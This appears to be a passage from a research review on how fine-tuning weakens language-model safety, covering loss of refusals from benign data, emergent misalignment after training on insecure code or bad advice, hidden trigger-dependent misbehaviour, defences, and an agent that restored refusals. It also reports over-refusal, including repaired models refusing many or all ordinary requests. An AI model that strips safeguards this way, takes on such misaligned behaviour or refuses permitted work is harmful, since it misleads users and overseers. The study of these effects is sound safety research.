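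Guo and colleagues have evidence that a retrained model keeps much of its ability to refuse harmful requests. They started the responses of two retrained Llama models with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". In a model that had been through extra safety training on about 10,000 examples, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. In another, with only 256 extra examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. Both results fit the idea that ordinary training changes how a response begins and leaves much of the rest unchanged.

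They also copied the final layer's activations from the original model into the retrained one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This result does little to locate the damage, because the final layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so copying it should restore most of the original behaviour wherever the damage began.

The content of the answers also matters. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on those answers. Its compliance with unsafe instructions rose far less than when it was trained on the original answers. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain most of the increase seen with the original answers.

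Wang, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that correcting over-refusal by training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones, even though nothing in the data is harmful.

To test this, they made four datasets with the same 100 helpful answers but different wordings of the requests. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training on each set, the average harmfulness of its responses to harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Training on the original wordings gave 1.00, about the same as before training. They ran each version only once, but harmfulness rose with the initial refusal rate, as the account predicts.

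Tuning a model on harmless requests that it initially refuses does not always make it comply with harmful ones. In another experiment, the model at first refused 94% of the harmless requests in one dataset and 91% in a second. The first dataset had a superficial cue that the model could learn to ignore, and after tuning on it, the model complied with 5% of harmful requests. Tuning on the second, which had no such cue, led it to comply with 69%.

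If the direction of the change is what matters, training the model to *refuse* the same requests should leave its safety intact. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried this with 1,000 requests, changing only the response the model had to learn:

| Response in the training data | Harmful requests not refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1% | 3% |
| Helpful answers | 94% | 3.5% |
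| One fixed refusal | 0% | 100% |
| 154 different refusals | 0% | 66.5% |

The models trained on refusals stayed safe, as predicted, but they also refused most or all ordinary requests, so the researchers call the question unresolved. A better test would need a different refusal for every request, so that the model could not just learn one sentence. The 94% figure counts every response without a stock refusal phrase, but that model's responses averaged 2.82 out of 5 for harmfulness, so many of them were not fully harmful.

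This account cannot be the whole explanation. Ordinary Alpaca requests seldom provoke a refusal, and training on 1,000 of them barely affected safety in these experiments. Yet Guo and colleagues' models lost most of their refusals after training on 100. The difference may come from the training method, because these experiments used LoRA, while Guo and colleagues changed all the weights.

If the account is right, it complicates efforts to reduce over-refusal, because the usual remedy is to train on helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The problem may be manageable, since unsafe responses barely rose when Li and colleagues added such examples to a dataset of harmful requests with safe responses. Having both kinds of example in the same dataset probably helps the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

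### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on responses containing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way, so the content of the responses caused the change.

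The best-known figure from that study is that about 20% of answers were misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that this figure comes from eight questions the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models with two seeds each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, showed it with both seeds. Three more showed it with one. The effect tended to grow with model size.

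That threshold seems to apply to insecure code and not to bad advice. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights by training it on risky financial advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on the same kind of advice raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to prompts outside those subjects 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

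These rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran eight open models and thirteen datasets through one procedure, with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including abusive and toxic content, deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, since a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained to do so has only learned its task.

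For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the change, rather than the subject or the retraining itself. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of emergent misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so we can't tell from a high rate whether a model has become more toxic.

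Emergent misalignment is the same kind of generalisation that Solaiman and Dennison saw with their 80 careful answers, except that it makes the model's behaviour worse instead of better. Researchers still disagree about why it happens. One view is that training strengthens a misaligned character the model had already learned to imitate, and another is that the model picks up the intent that the data implies.

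### Keeping safety or restoring it

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing defences into several families. Some add safety data to the later training, some filter the training data, and others keep the model close to a safe reference version.

Adding safety data is the simplest fix, and it needs few examples. Guo and colleagues retrained a model on 100 harmless examples, then brought the share of harmful requests it answered back to 0% by training it on 10 safety examples. After retraining on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Mixing safety examples in from the start should also work, as it did for Bianchi and colleagues, though the *DataRx* results show that noisy safety data can backfire. Guo and colleagues' main results leave out harmless requests that look dangerous, so we don't know whether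 the repaired models had become too ready to refuse.

Filtering helps when the new data contains abuse, as conversations from public forums often do. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, cite earlier work in which a chatbot became toxic when just 1% of its training conversations were toxic. Because classifiers make mistakes, their method keeps each flagged conversation but replaces the toxic reply with a safe one, either a stock sentence or a sympathetic response that another model writes to fit the context. They train the chatbot on the repaired data, then apply DPO using pairs of safe and toxic replies. They report that this reduced toxicity even when the classifier missed most examples of one type.

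Filtering would not have helped with Dolly, which contained nothing toxic to remove. A safety classifier also flagged none of the examples in *Safety Offset Learning*, but training on them weakened refusals in all three models tested.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early as a remedy for emergent misalignment. They saved versions of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. In five of seven cases, that version had learned at least 90% of the task. This is encouraging, but finding no significant difference does not prove there is none. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three other remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it still appeared when the prompt contained certain triggers, including harmless ones, so a standard test would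 not reveal it.

A misaligned model may seem quicker to repair than it is when the good training answers are longer than the bad ones. Rao and colleagues first found that about 40 examples of good financial advice realigned their model, which then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

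In November 2026, Skye and Eam used an AI agent to restore refusals in a version of Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed them (*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, 2026). The agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, had 12 hours and one graphics card to make the model safe again while keeping it useful. It wrote training conversations, trained a LoRA adapter on them, tested the result on 338 questions, and then started again from a fresh adapter, using what it had learned. The dataset it finally chose had 1,098 distinct conversations. In one, the assistant declines to tell a client that a repair is finished when nobody has begun it, and offers to help with an honest update.

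Skye and Eam withheld another 337 questions until the agent had made its choice. A model graded each response three times, and the table counts each grade separately.

| Held-out result | Google's release | Refusals removed | Restored by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a harmful request | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Refused a harmless request | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

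The restored model gave harmful help less often than Google's release, but it refused about three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had decided in advance that refusals of harmless requests could rise by no more than five points, and the model exceeded that limit on the held-out questions. Its combined score still rose from 45.5 to 93.3, compared with 79.5 for Google's release.

The held-out questions also came from XSTest and StrongREJECT, the same two public tests as the agent's practice questions. Different questions might have revealed more problems. The experiment did not measure toxicity, but it does show that supervised data alone can bring refusals back, and that an agent can now write that data without people choosing the examples.

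### What to measure after each retraining

A developer should run the same tests on the model just before and just after retraining, with the same prompts, settings and classifier. The toxicity prompts should include severe ones. On the random prompts, Gemma-2-2B's toxicity rate rose from 0.2% to 1.4% after retraining on Dolly, which would be easy to overlook in a small test. On the severe prompts, it rose from 1.1% to 10.0%.

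Tests of refusal need both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since several of the repairs described above could produce a model that refuses every harmful request but also many harmless ones. It also helps to read the model's replies when it does not refuse. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) includes a checklist for judging whether such replies are specific and convincing enough to cause harm, or merely incoherent.

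Neither of these tests is likely to catch emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, even though their model was giving harmful answers to harmless questions. The developer therefore also needs to test the model on ordinary questions from outside the subject of the training data, and on some prompts that resemble the training data in form, in case the behaviour depends on a trigger. The developer should also test general ability, because a model that has become incoherent can look safer or less safe than it is.

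One run is not enough to compare two datasets or two remedies. Fraser and colleagues recommend using several seeds and sampling repeatedly at every temperature users can choose. In one of their examples, a model received the same hateful request twice, and its first response scolded the user while its second was xenophobic abuse.
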